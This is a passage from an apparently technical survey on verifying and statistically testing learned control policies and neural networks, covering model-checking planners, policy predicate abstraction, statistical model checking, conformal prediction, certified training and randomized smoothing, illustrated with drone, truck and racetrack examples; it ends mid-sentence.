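This is a worst-case result, but Yang and colleagues also observed the effect in practice. When they ran several existing algorithms on the two-button problem, the number of samples needed rose steeply as *p* fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

The simplest way to make the goal learnable is to add a deadline, but this changes the task. In the street example, a drone that creeps forward eventually delivers 91 percent of its parcels, and one that pushes on delivers 86 percent. Within three steps, however, the creeping drone delivers only 48 percent and the other delivers 83 percent. A designer who adds a short deadline would therefore get the policy of pushing on, which is more dangerous.

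Another remedy is to assume a minimum probability for every transition that can happen. If that minimum is 1 percent, then 300 tries without a given result are enough to rule it out with 95 percent confidence. The assumption is reasonable for a game with dice, but for a drone it would require knowing that no relevant gust is rarer than some stated frequency, which flight data alone cannot show.

Palasamudram and colleagues did without this knowledge by giving up the fixed number of samples. In stage *k*, their algorithm assumes that the smallest probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and collects enough data to get within 1/2ᵏ of the best policy with an error probability of 1/2ᵏ. At some stage the assumption becomes true. The error probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and every policy after some point is exactly optimal. On standard test problems,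 optimal policies appeared quickly. But the user cannot tell when that point has been reached, because it depends on the unknown probabilities.

Checking a finished policy is no easier. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) consider a policy that waits at a gate, which opens with a tiny probability at each step. The policy eventually gets through with probability 1, but until someone has seen the gate open, the data look the same as for a gate that is locked forever. The researchers prove that no method can learn or check a supermartingale certificate for such a policy from a number of samples fixed in advance, unless the user knows a lower limit on the probabilities. With such a limit, the user can learn a model accurate enough for a certificate computed on it to hold in the real environment. Their theorem's accuracy requirement is conservative,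 and in their experiments certificates often remained valid even when the model fell short of it.

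## How did the planning community check learned policies?

AI planners and model checkers both search a model of actions and their results, so in the late 1990s researchers in Italy built planners out of model checkers. *Planning via Model Checking* (Cimatti, Giunchiglia and Traverso, 1997) describes a planner called MBP, which uses symbolic model checking, a hardware verification technique that processes large sets of states together. MBP always stops, and either returns an optimal plan or reports that no plan exists.

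*Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, by Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, dealt with actions that can have several results. A strong plan reaches the goal whichever result occurs. For example, the drone from the shield example might have to reach 4E or 5E when a building occupies cells 5A to 5D. The drone can move only north or east, and wind may push it diagonally to the northeast.

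1. Start with the two goal cells.
2. Add every cell where some move leads into the set whatever the wind does. From 4D, flying north ends in 4E or 5E, so 4D joins.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. 3D joins next (fly east), then 3C (north), 2C (east) and 2B (north).

The recorded moves form the plan. It works because each move from 2B onward takes the drone to a cell that joined the set earlier, so the drone arrives in at most five moves. The calculation for a shield is similar, but it adds the cells from which the wind can force the drone into the set, rather than those from which the drone can reach the set whatever the wind does.

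*Conformant Planning via Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 1999) showed how to compute plans for uncertain situations in which the agent cannot observe anything as it acts. The main obstacle was state explosion, and *Abstraction in Planning via Model Checking* (Cimatti, Giunchiglia and Roveri, 1998) proposed simplifying the model to reduce it.

Planning researchers later trained neural networks to choose actions, partly because a trained policy can respond in real time. Sam Toyer and colleagues introduced one well-known design, the action schema network (ASNet), in 2018. An action schema is a template such as "move block *x* from *y* onto *z*". An ASNet has a small module for each action and each fact in a problem, and the modules for actions from the same template share weights. A policy trained on small problems can therefore run on larger ones.

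An ASNet does not come with a proof that its actions lead to the goal. *Debugging a Policy*, by Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, reports that one trained policy solved all 50 problems in its domain, while another solved only 6 of 51. A problem that an ASNet fails to solve may still have an easy solution, whereas MBP fails to produce a plan only when none exists.

### Grouping states by predicates

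*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) presented a method for proving that a trained policy never reaches an unsafe state. The method, policy predicate abstraction, groups states by a few true-or-false statements, called predicates, and searches the groups instead of the individual states. People had to supply the predicates until *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated this step.

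Suppose a truck must take packages across a bridge that can carry only two. The truck starts empty, has room for five packages and loads two at a time. The network has the truck load if it holds fewer than two packages, and otherwise has it drive onto the bridge.

1. The tool groups the states by two predicates, "on the bridge" and "more than two packages". It asks a logic solver which groups the network can move between. A truck with one package would load two more and then drive, so the search finds a path to the unsafe group: load, drive.
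2. The tool replays this path from the real start. The empty truck loads two packages and drives, which is allowed, so the path is spurious. The tool adds the predicate "at least one package", because loading leads to more than two packages only from there.
3. The next search finds the path load, load, drive. The truck could really do this and would end up on the bridge with four packages. But the network drives when it has two packages. The path appeared only because the same group includes trucks with one package, where the network does load. The tool adds "at least two packages" to separate the two cases.
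4. The search now finds no path to the unsafe group, so the policy is safe.

The network would overload a truck that held exactly one package, but the truck never holds exactly one. Step 3 is specific to learned policies because the error comes from the network's decision, not from how the truck works. Every refinement separates at least two states from the same group. There are finitely many states, so the process must end, given enough time.

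Each question to the solver concerns a single decision, so it involves only one copy of the network. The tool first simplifies the question by letting whole-number variables take fractional values, then passes it to Marabou, a successor to the network verifier Reluplex. If this relaxed question has no solution, the move between the groups is impossible. If Marabou finds a solution with, say, 1.4 packages, the tool tries again twice, once with at most one package and once with at least two.

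Vinzent and colleagues tested the first version of policy predicate abstraction on a racing game, a simple transport problem, a sliding-tile puzzle, and Blocksworld, in which an agent restacks blocks. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, and each run had 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. Listing every state the policy could reach took less than a second for the racing game but ran out of memory on everything else. Bounded model checking looks for unsafe paths of a given length and needs one copy of the network for every step. It found some short unsafe paths, but outside the racing game it never got beyond seven steps. Policy predicate abstraction proved the Blocksworld policies safe for runs of any length.

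That success depended on well-chosen predicates. With too few, the groups were large and the questions about the network became expensive. With too many, the number of groups exploded. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticises the method for requiring hand-picked predicates, access to the network's internals and a formal model of the problem. Automatic refinement removed the first requirement, with these results:

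| Problem | Policies | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Undecided after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 4 blocks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocksworld, 6 blocks | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Sliding tiles | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transport | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a leading general-purpose model checker. None of its six methods proved any policy safe, although some found violations faster. nuXmv was not designed for neural networks, so this result shows the value of specialised tools more than a weakness in nuXmv. The difficulty with eight blocks is more worrying, because eight-block problems are small for a planner and the networks have at most 128 hidden units.

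The first versions considered every possible outcome, however unlikely. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) instead bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. This makes counterexamples much more complicated, because one path may not be enough. If the limit is 10 percent, for example, it takes three paths with a probability of 4 percent each to exceed it. All the paths must begin in the same start state, and the network must actually follow each of them. In some runs, the tool collected more than 10,000 paths for one counterexample.

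The tool finished on 16 of 32 test cases. For one four-block policy, it placed the risk between 17 and 19 percent. Ten of the 16 finished cases involved very unsafe policies, with a risk of at least 95 percent. On the transport problems, the tool ran out of time or memory after narrowing the risk only to between 10 and 100 percent. General probabilistic model checkers, including PRISM and Storm, solved just one of the cases between them.

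### Failures the policy could have avoided

Other planning researchers tested policies instead of proving them safe. Some also estimated success rates from simulated runs, which is called deep statistical model checking. Steinmetz and colleagues began by asking when a failure is due to the policy. They call a state *s* a bug if some other policy would do better from *s* than the policy π being tested. Formally, *s* is a bug if *V*^π(*s*), the result π achieves from *s*, differs from *V*\*(*s*), the best achievable result.

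Planners count a policy's failure as a bug only if another policy could have avoided it, so a bug differs from a safety violation. A crash violates the safety property "always not crashed" even if no policy could have prevented it, but an unavoidable crash is not a bug. If a truck never leaves the depot when it could have delivered its packages, its policy has a bug, even though it violates no safety property. The planners' definition is useful for improving a policy but less useful for deciding whether to use one, since a policy without bugs can still be dangerous in an environment where no policy is safe.

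Deciding whether a state is a bug may require finding the best plan, and people often train a policy precisely because that is too hard. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore use test oracles, which are quicker checks that confirm some bugs and miss others. Planning researchers have many methods for computing a lower limit on the cost of a plan, but these don't help. If the policy's plan costs 12 and the lower limit is 8, the best plan might still cost 12. A plan that costs 10 shows that the state is a bug, even if nobody knows whether that plan is the best. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that cost limits can confirm a bug only when they include a better plan than the policy's.

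Their oracles look for better plans in several ways:

- Try every sequence of up to two actions, then let the policy take over. If one of these attempts does better, the original state is a bug.
- Give the policy's plan to Aras, an existing program that shortens plans.
- If every action can be undone, the goal remains reachable from everywhere, so any failure to reach it is a bug.
- Go back to an earlier state. Suppose the policy's plan costs 10 from state *s*₀ and 20 from a state three steps away. If undoing those steps costs 3, the total is only 13, so the second state is a bug.

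The test states come from random walks of up to five steps, starting from states already in the collection. The walks favour states from which the policy takes a long time to reach the goal. A filter keeps only states that contain a new fact or a new pair of facts, which makes the collection more varied.

Steinmetz and colleagues tested ASNets only on problems that the policies had solved from the normal starting state. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the problems in each domain.

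| Domain | Benchmark problems solved | Test states where the policy missed a reachable goal | Solved test states with a cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 of 30 | 64% | 57% |
| Satellite | 16 of 20 | 86% | 75% |
| Scanalyzer | 50 of 50 | 29% | 16% |
| Gripper | 35 of 35 | 0% | 90% |
| Floortile | 14 of 20 | 5% | 49% |
| Spanner | 40 of 40 | 0% | 0% |

The Scanalyzer policy had a perfect benchmark score, yet it failed from 29 percent of the test states even though the goal was reachable. In Spanner, a worker collects tools along a one-way route and cannot go back for any left behind. The Spanner policy failed in about 140 of 143 test states per problem, but none of these failures was a bug, because the random walk had already made the goal unreachable. Counting failures alone would have ranked this policy among the worst.

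The random walks were deliberately biased towards finding failures, so these percentages are not failure rates in normal use. Without that bias, the share of missed goals in Blocksworld fell from 64 to about 9 percent. Many bug states are neighbours and may share a cause. The averages imply roughly 11,000 missed-goal states in the seven domains where every action can be undone, but in a typical Blocksworld problem such states formed only about eight connected regions.

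A later type of oracle compares how the policy does in two states, one of which is known to be easier, such as the same delivery with more fuel. If the policy does worse in the easier state, that state is a bug, and the oracle can identify it without a better plan. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* shows how to construct such comparisons automatically.

### From a bug to a repair

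A bug state shows that something goes wrong later in the run, but not which decision is responsible. If a car accelerates towards a wall, every earlier state from which it could have stayed safe is also a bug, including one 27 steps earlier. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) define a fault as a decision that can take the agent from a state where some policy is certain to be safe to a state where no policy is.

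Suppose the drone flies east from 1A and crashes into the building at 5A. From 2A onwards, the wind could have forced a crash whatever the drone did, so the fault is the decision to fly east from 1A, where flying north would have kept the drone out of danger. Jain and colleagues work backwards along a run that ended badly and check only the states they need, whereas a shield would compute the whole safe region in advance. They found that this was often quick, because deciding whether an agent can stay safe is easier than finding its best plan. One version allows the alternative policy to differ from the learned one only once per run, which identifies states where changing a single decision would be enough to keep the agent safe.

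*Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a loop for repairing these faults. It searches for unsafe runs, locates the faults, changes the policy, and repeats. When the search finds no more faults, a verifier checks the policy, and any unsafe run it finds goes back into the loop.

The policies are tree ensembles instead of neural networks. Each decision tree applies a series of tests to the state, such as whether the speed is below 5, and ends at a leaf that stores a score for every action. The policy adds up the scores from all the trees and takes the action with the highest total. Cascioli and colleagues report that earlier work had shown such policies can perform as well as neural ones in these problems.

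Trees are also easier to repair, because a state uses only one leaf in each tree. Suppose two trees give "east" scores of 3 and 2 in cell 1A and give "north" scores of 2 and 2. East wins 5 to 4, but lowering the first tree's score for "east" from 3 to 1.9 reverses the decision. For a set of faults, a mixed-integer solver finds the smallest total change to the leaf scores that reverses every faulty decision. The scores also change in other states that use the same leaves, which can correct similar faults nobody has found yet.

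The repair loop keeps a list of all the faults found so far, and every new version of the policy must avoid them, so it cannot undo earlier fixes as Pulina and Tacchella's retraining could. If the problem has finitely many states and a safe policy exists from every start, the loop will eventually produce a safe policy, given unlimited time and memory.

In experiments on 13 domains, the loop made policies substantially safer in almost every case and rarely reduced how often they reached the goal. The verifier often ran out of time, but in some cases it proved the final policy safe. A safe policy existed in 12 of the 13 domains. Where none exists, reaching the goal may require some risk, so avoiding every fault may not make sense. Testing can also guide retraining. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose this for reinforcement learning in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number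 of Bugs*. Ordinary retraining applies to neural networks too, but it does not guarantee that the new policy avoids the old faults.

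## What can be concluded from a finite number of runs?

Simulation still works when a verifier runs out of time or memory. It only needs a program that can run the controller and its environment together, so the network can be any size. But it is hard to work out what we can conclude about the next million runs from a thousand successful ones.

In statistical model checking, a tool simulates many runs, checks each one against the specification, and estimates the probability that the property holds, with a stated confidence. Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons introduced the approach in 2002. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, describe two restrictions on the basic method. First, each run must settle the property in a finite time. "No crash within 1,000 steps" qualifies, but "never a crash" doesn't, because a crash could still happen after the simulation stops. Second, every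 choice in the model must have a probability. If the model leaves another driver's behaviour open, the simulator has no distribution to sample from. Some tools then choose at random, so their estimates apply to erratic drivers rather than the worst ones. A learned policy helps with the second restriction because it makes the choices that an MDP leaves to the agent.

### How many runs are enough?

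Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the margins for estimated transition probabilities, also applies to whole runs. Solved for the number of runs, it becomes

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. An error of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence takes 18,445 runs. If the drone crashes in 369 of them, or 2 percent, the tester can report a crash probability between 1 and 3 percent. Extra confidence is cheap, since 99 percent takes 26,492 runs. Extra precision is expensive, and an error of 0.001 takes 1.8 million. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula at all.

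Often a tester only needs to know whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose at least 98 percent of a drone's flights must succeed. No practical number of flights can distinguish 98 percent from 97.999, so the tester chooses an indifference region, a range in which either verdict is acceptable. If the region runs from 97 to 99 percent and the tester allows a 5 percent chance of error on each side, a fixed-sample test needs about 520 flights and accepts the drone if at most nine fail.

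The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised, can stop earlier. It compares how well success rates of 97 and 99 percent explain the results so far, using a ratio that starts at 1:

1. After each success, multiply the ratio by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.
2. After each failure, multiply it by 0.03/0.01, or 3.
3. Accept the drone if the ratio falls to 1/19, and reject it if the ratio reaches 19. Otherwise, fly again.

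The limit of 19 is 0.95/0.05. A drone passes after 145 successes in a row and fails if it crashes three times in the first 20 flights. It takes about 54 successes to offset one crash. If the true success rate is 99 percent, the test needs roughly 300 flights on average.

### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that many statistical model checkers give wrong results more often than they claim. A common cause is the textbook interval

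p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share of failures. If no flight fails, p̂ is zero and so is the width of the interval, so the tool reports with "95 percent confidence" that the drone never crashes. A drone with a true crash rate of 1 percent gets through 50 flights without a crash about 60 percent of the time, and the interval is wrong every time that happens.

Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution and misses the true probability no more often than its confidence level allows. It needs fewer runs than Hoeffding's formula. For an error of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, fewer than 10,000 runs are enough.

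Even this interval becomes unsound if a tester recalculates it after every flight and stops once it is narrow enough. The interval is narrower when crashes are rare, so a tester whose first flights happen to have few crashes stops early. Wald's test avoids the problem because its limits account for a decision after every flight.

Average costs are harder to estimate than probabilities. Suppose a flight normally costs 1 unit, but one in a million costs 10 million. The true average is about 11, yet a sample of a thousand flights will almost certainly average 1. Budde and colleagues therefore use the structure of the model to bound how large the total cost can be, or how much the extreme cases can affect the average.

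### Where a trained driver crashes

Machine learning researchers often judge a policy by how frequently it agrees with an expert, but this measure can miss failures. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives the example of a policy on a frozen lake that matches the expert in every state except one, where it walks into a hole. Its accuracy is almost perfect, but it may fall in on many of its runs. Simulating complete runs would reveal this.

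*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game, in which a car moves across a grid. At each step the car can change its speed by at most one unit along each axis, which gives nine possible actions. The road is slippery, so an action has no effect 20 percent of the time. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units learned to drive, earning 100 points for reaching the goal and losing between 20 and 50 for a crash. With larger penalties, the network learned to keep the car still or drive it in circles.

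A statistical model checker called modes simulated runs from each cell of the track, with the car starting at rest and the network's output determining the action at every step. It continued until it had estimated each probability to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence.

The results form a map of the crash risk, which was mostly below 10 percent on the smallest of three tracks but above 50 percent over significant parts of the other two. The researchers also tested a network on an icy road where actions failed half the time and compared it with the best possible policy, which they computed by exhaustive model checking. The network matched the best policy only near the goal, which means that much of the risk elsewhere came from the network rather than the ice.

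Training statistics did not show some of these faults. On the largest track, the average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training runs, but the chance of reaching the goal from one area near the start dropped below 25 percent. On a ring-shaped track, a network whose training runs always began at the starting line happened to find the goal by the bottom route first and never learned to drive the top part. Starting the training runs from random cells fixed this.

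The researchers later enlarged one track until its model had almost 150 million states, and the number of runs needed per cell hardly increased. Half-trained networks needed the most runs because their results were mixed. Barely trained networks nearly always crash and well-trained ones nearly always reach the goal, so a few runs are enough for either.

The stated confidence applies to each cell separately. On a grid of 30 by 33 cells, about 50 of the 990 estimates could be off by more than 0.01. By Hoeffding's formula, 95 percent confidence in all 990 estimates at once would take about 53,000 runs per cell, less than three times the number needed for one estimate alone.

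*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* notes that the method can treat the network as a black box but requires an executable formal model of the environment. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by working with any simulator that has the Gymnasium interface, a standard in reinforcement learning. The guarantee then applies to the simulator's behavior, whether or not that behavior is realistic.

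### Failures too rare to see

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that fewer than one flight in a million ends in a crash. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the probability of *n* flights without a crash would be

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ,

which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about three million. Three million flights without a failure therefore support the claim at 95 percent confidence. If one of the flights crashes, the tester needs about 4.7 million. At one second of computing per simulated flight, three million take 35 days on a single processor, which is feasible. Three million real flights of an experimental drone are not.

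Published evaluations are often much smaller. *ROVER* (2025) examines a policy for the video game Mario Kart using 100 recorded runs. Even if all 100 had obeyed a given rule, the policy could still break it in almost 3 percent of runs.

Testers can reduce the number of runs by choosing them more carefully. In *STMC* (2020), Roohi, Wang and colleagues divided the range of random inputs into many slices and sampled from each one. Combined with other techniques, this cut the number of samples more than threefold on average. For rare events, *ActivFORMS* (2019) points to importance sampling and importance splitting.

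In importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects the estimated crash rate to account for this. Suppose a violent gust occurs on one flight in a million, and the simulator produces it on one flight in ten, or 100,000 times as often. Each crash after such a gust then counts as 1/100,000 of a crash. If 50 of 1,000 simulated flights crash this way, the estimate is 0.05/100,000, or one crash in two million flights. The tester has to know how often the gusts really occur. If crashes have another rare cause that nobody thought to make more common, the simulation will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

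Importance splitting copies runs that come close to failure. If one flight in 100 gets within 10 metres of a building, one in 100 of those gets within 1 metre, and one in 100 of those crashes, the overall risk is one in a million. The tester can estimate each of the three probabilities from a few thousand runs by restarting from saved near misses.

In adaptive stress testing, a second learning program controls the disturbances, such as the wind, and earns rewards for causing a crash with disturbances that are as likely as possible. This can find plausible accidents quickly, but it doesn't measure how often they happen, and a search that finds none may have missed them.

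Sampling can also replace the yes-or-no answer of an open-loop verifier with a probability. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* estimates how likely a randomly drawn input is to violate a property. When violations exist, the estimate shows how common they are, while a verifier reports only that the property fails.

### Guarantees for the next run

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to bound the next one with a chosen probability. Suppose a program predicts a drone's path under its learned controller. Engineers make 99 calibration flights and, for each one, record the greatest distance between the predicted and actual paths. The 95th smallest of these distances is, say, 1.8 metres. On the next flight, the drone will stay within 1.8 metres of its predicted path with a probability of at least 95 percent. If the predicted path stays more than 1.8 metres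 from every building, the drone will avoid them all with at least that probability.

The proof assumes that the 100 flights are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new flight's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and it is within the limit for 95 of those ranks. This argument requires no knowledge of the controller, the wind or the prediction program. In general, to cover a share *c* of future flights with *m* calibration flights, engineers set the limit at the error with rank (*m* + 1)*c*, rounded up. Rare failures still require many calibration flights, because covering all but one flight in a million takes at least 999,999.

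The 95 percent is an average over all the sets of calibration flights the engineers might have made, and a particular set may have been unusually calm. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a second probability, the confidence that the limit calculated from a particular set covers at least 95 percent of flights. In the drone example, this confidence is about 56 percent. If the engineers use the 98th smallest distance instead of the 95th, the confidence rises to 96 percent.

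Hashemi and colleagues apply the method to networks that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. Exact verifiers can't handle networks this large. Separate statistical guarantees for each pixel don't help much either. If each of 100,000 pixels has a guarantee of 99.999 percent, the permitted errors can add up to 100 percent for the whole image. The researchers instead enclose the network's outputs for a sample of altered images in a convex shape, and use conformal prediction to decide how far to enlarge it. The guarantee covers a stated share of altered images drawn from a distribution the tester chooses. An attacker can ignore that distribution and search for the few images the guarantee leaves out.

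### When conditions change

The guarantee can fail if the new flight differs systematically from the calibration flights. Suppose all 99 calibration flights took place in clear weather, but one new flight in ten is in fog. The 95 percent guarantee still holds for the clear flights, but nothing is known about the foggy ones, so the overall guarantee drops to 0.9 × 95, or 85.5 percent. If every new flight is in fog, there is no guarantee. Statistical model checking has the same weakness when the real world differs from the simulator.

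Engineers can correct for some changes. For example, they can give the windy calibration flights more weight if strong winds have become twice as common. But they can't do this for fog if none of the calibration flights encountered it.

The engineers can also cause the shift themselves if they respond to the 1.8-metre limit by choosing new routes or retraining the controller. The drone will then meet different situations and make different errors, so they need new calibration flights. Successive moments within one flight aren't exchangeable either, since a drone that is off course now will probably still be off course a tenth of a second later, so the example uses one number per flight.

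A single limit can also be too cautious for most situations. For example, a camera may locate a nearby runway much more precisely than a distant one. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) varies the limit with the state of the system and combines it with symbolic verification. This approach is promising because engineers can often write equations for how the machine moves, but nobody can write them for everything a camera might see. The result is still only as reliable as the calibration data.

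### Sampling in a competition for proofs

Two tools in VNN-COMP 2025 used statistical methods to answer questions that called for a proof. NNV normally uses star sets, but it also has a conformal mode for large networks. Its developers acknowledge in Kaulen and colleagues' report that this mode offers only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox runs the network on inputs spread evenly over the permitted set, then uses an optimiser to search for even higher and lower outputs. If the resulting range avoids the forbidden outputs, SobolBox reports the property as proved. Its own description calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

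The table shows where the two tools gave wrong or unsupported answers under the competition's strict and tolerant scoring.

| Tool and benchmark | Strict scoring | Tolerant scoring |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox, sentence classifiers | 21 | 403 |
| SobolBox, SAT ReLU | 33 | 33 |
| SobolBox, aircraft networks | 1 | 1 |
| SobolBox, total | 55 | 437 |
| NNV, CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 0 | 19 |

The strict totals are probably too low. On the sentence classifiers, α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080 queries, so at most 433 properties could hold. Yet the strict scoring also credited SobolBox with 795 correct proofs, 382 of which the tolerant scoring rejected. On the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, the strict scoring accepted 190 proofs from NNV and 29 counterexamples from α,β-CROWN, which cannot all be right. NNV scored highest on that benchmark under the strict scoring, with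 1,900 points, and lowest under the tolerant scoring, with −1,140.

NNV's conformal mode probably produced those 190 proofs, since NNV produced only 172 on the much smaller sentence classifiers. If so, the 19 rejected answers don't show that its statistics were wrong. A statement that 99.9 percent of altered images keep their label can be true even if an attacker can find one that doesn't. But such a statement doesn't answer the competition's question, which concerned every permitted image.

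SAT ReLU is an extreme case of the same mismatch. Half of its properties are false, but only inputs of exactly 0 or 1 can violate them, so a point drawn uniformly at random from the permitted set has zero probability of being a violation. SobolBox found only 10 of the 50 violations.

Sampling worked much better on some networks with few inputs. SobolBox correctly settled all 60 queries about an aircraft taxiing controller with four inputs, and all 32 about a set of networks with two inputs. On many of the collision avoidance queries it took about three seconds. NNV also starts by simulating a fixed number of inputs, but only to look for violations. If it finds none, it moves on to reachability analysis.

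## Which guarantees did machine learning researchers build themselves?

Verifiers such as Reluplex try to prove properties of a network after it has been trained. In the same years, machine learning researchers were developing their own guarantees, usually by changing how the network was trained.

Machine learning researchers started from adversarial training. For each training image, a program searches the permitted changes for one that makes the network misclassify the image, and the network is then trained on the altered version. This works well against known attacks, but the search may miss the worst change, so it doesn't prove that the network is robust. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 of its range, the network still classified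 72 percent of the test images correctly. Yet a leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten.

### Certified training

Certified training replaces the attack with a guaranteed bound. Suppose the drone's network correctly scores "north" 3 points above "east" for some reading. Bound propagation shows that, with sensor noise, this lead stays between −1 and 7. Ordinary training calculates the error from the lead of 3, which leaves little to correct. Certified training calculates the error from the lower bound of −1 and adjusts the weights to raise that bound. Once the bound is above zero, the network is provably robust to that noise for that example.

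In 2018 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter trained networks on bounds from a linear relaxation. In the same year Sven Gowal and colleagues used plain interval arithmetic, a method known as interval bound propagation (IBP). To keep training stable, they minimised

κ · (ordinary error) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case error from the bounds),

and moved κ gradually from 1 to 0 while the permitted change grew from zero to its full size.

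Intervals are the loosest of the common bounds, but training with them produces the best networks. According to research cited by Mao and colleagues, this is probably because the error computed from tighter bounds can jump or change erratically as the weights change, which makes it hard to minimise.

Training with interval bounds lowers ordinary accuracy. Interval arithmetic ignores how units depend on each other, so training often has to shrink the weights to narrow the intervals, which limits what the network can learn.

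Newer methods relax this pressure. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around an image that an attack has found, and MTL-IBP mixes the interval error with the error on attacked images. Neither gives a true upper bound on the worst-case error, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a sound verifier still checks the finished network.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned these methods more thoroughly than earlier researchers had. The table shows the highest certified accuracy they list for each task, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and on which it is provably robust. The figures for ordinary training come from Mao and colleagues, who used the same type of network.

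| Images | Permitted change per pixel value | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 of the range | 99.5% | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.3% | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.3% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 48.0% | 39.8% | 30.7% |

For the larger change on CIFAR-10, plain IBP gave the best certified accuracy, which has barely changed from the 35.0 percent that researchers reported in 2021. Even these numbers are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues, like much of the field, chose the training settings by looking at the test images, a practice they call "clearly problematic". When they used separate images to choose the settings, the results were almost always worse.

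A certified network isn't necessarily the most robust one. When Mao and colleagues tested image changes of 2/255, the best certified network withstood attacks on 68 percent of the images, compared with 72 percent for the adversarially trained network that nobody could certify.

### Networks with a built-in limit

Another way to get a guarantee is to build the network so that its output cannot change quickly. The 2002 method for networks that replace lookup tables already relied on such a limit, the Lipschitz constant *L*. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how it works for a classifier. If the winning score leads by *m*, the prediction cannot change as long as the change to the image is shorter than

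*m* / (*L*√2).

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With *L* = 1 and a lead of 0.7, the safe radius is about 0.5. Calculating it takes a single run of the network.

Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid *L*, but it is often too large to be useful. For example, ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024. Designers therefore use layers that preserve lengths, as a rotation does, so that the product stays at 1. They also train the network to produce a large gap between its highest score and the next highest, because a smaller gap gives a smaller radius.

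Most networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters until Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built versions with one and two billion. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the larger network classified 57.0 percent of the images correctly, and 41.2 percent correctly with a certified radius of 36/255. A smaller version, trained with extra computer-generated images, reached 92.7 and 81.7 percent on the same two measures on CIFAR-10.

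The CIFAR-10 result covers much smaller changes than the results in the table, although it looks far better. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 2/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 111/255, roughly three times the certified radius. The method also doesn't work with the standard attention layers in transformers, because no Lipschitz constant holds for them over all inputs.

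### Adding noise on purpose

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided bounds on the network altogether. Their method adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let *p*_A be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and *p*_B the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier, which always returns the most probable class, then gives the same answer for every change to the image shorter than

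R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *p*. If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker who stays within this radius could change one pixel value by 163 of its 255 levels, or a hundred values by 16 levels each.

The proof works because changing the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. The worst possible network for a given shift splits the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to it. Even for that network, a shift of length *d* leaves the winning class with probability

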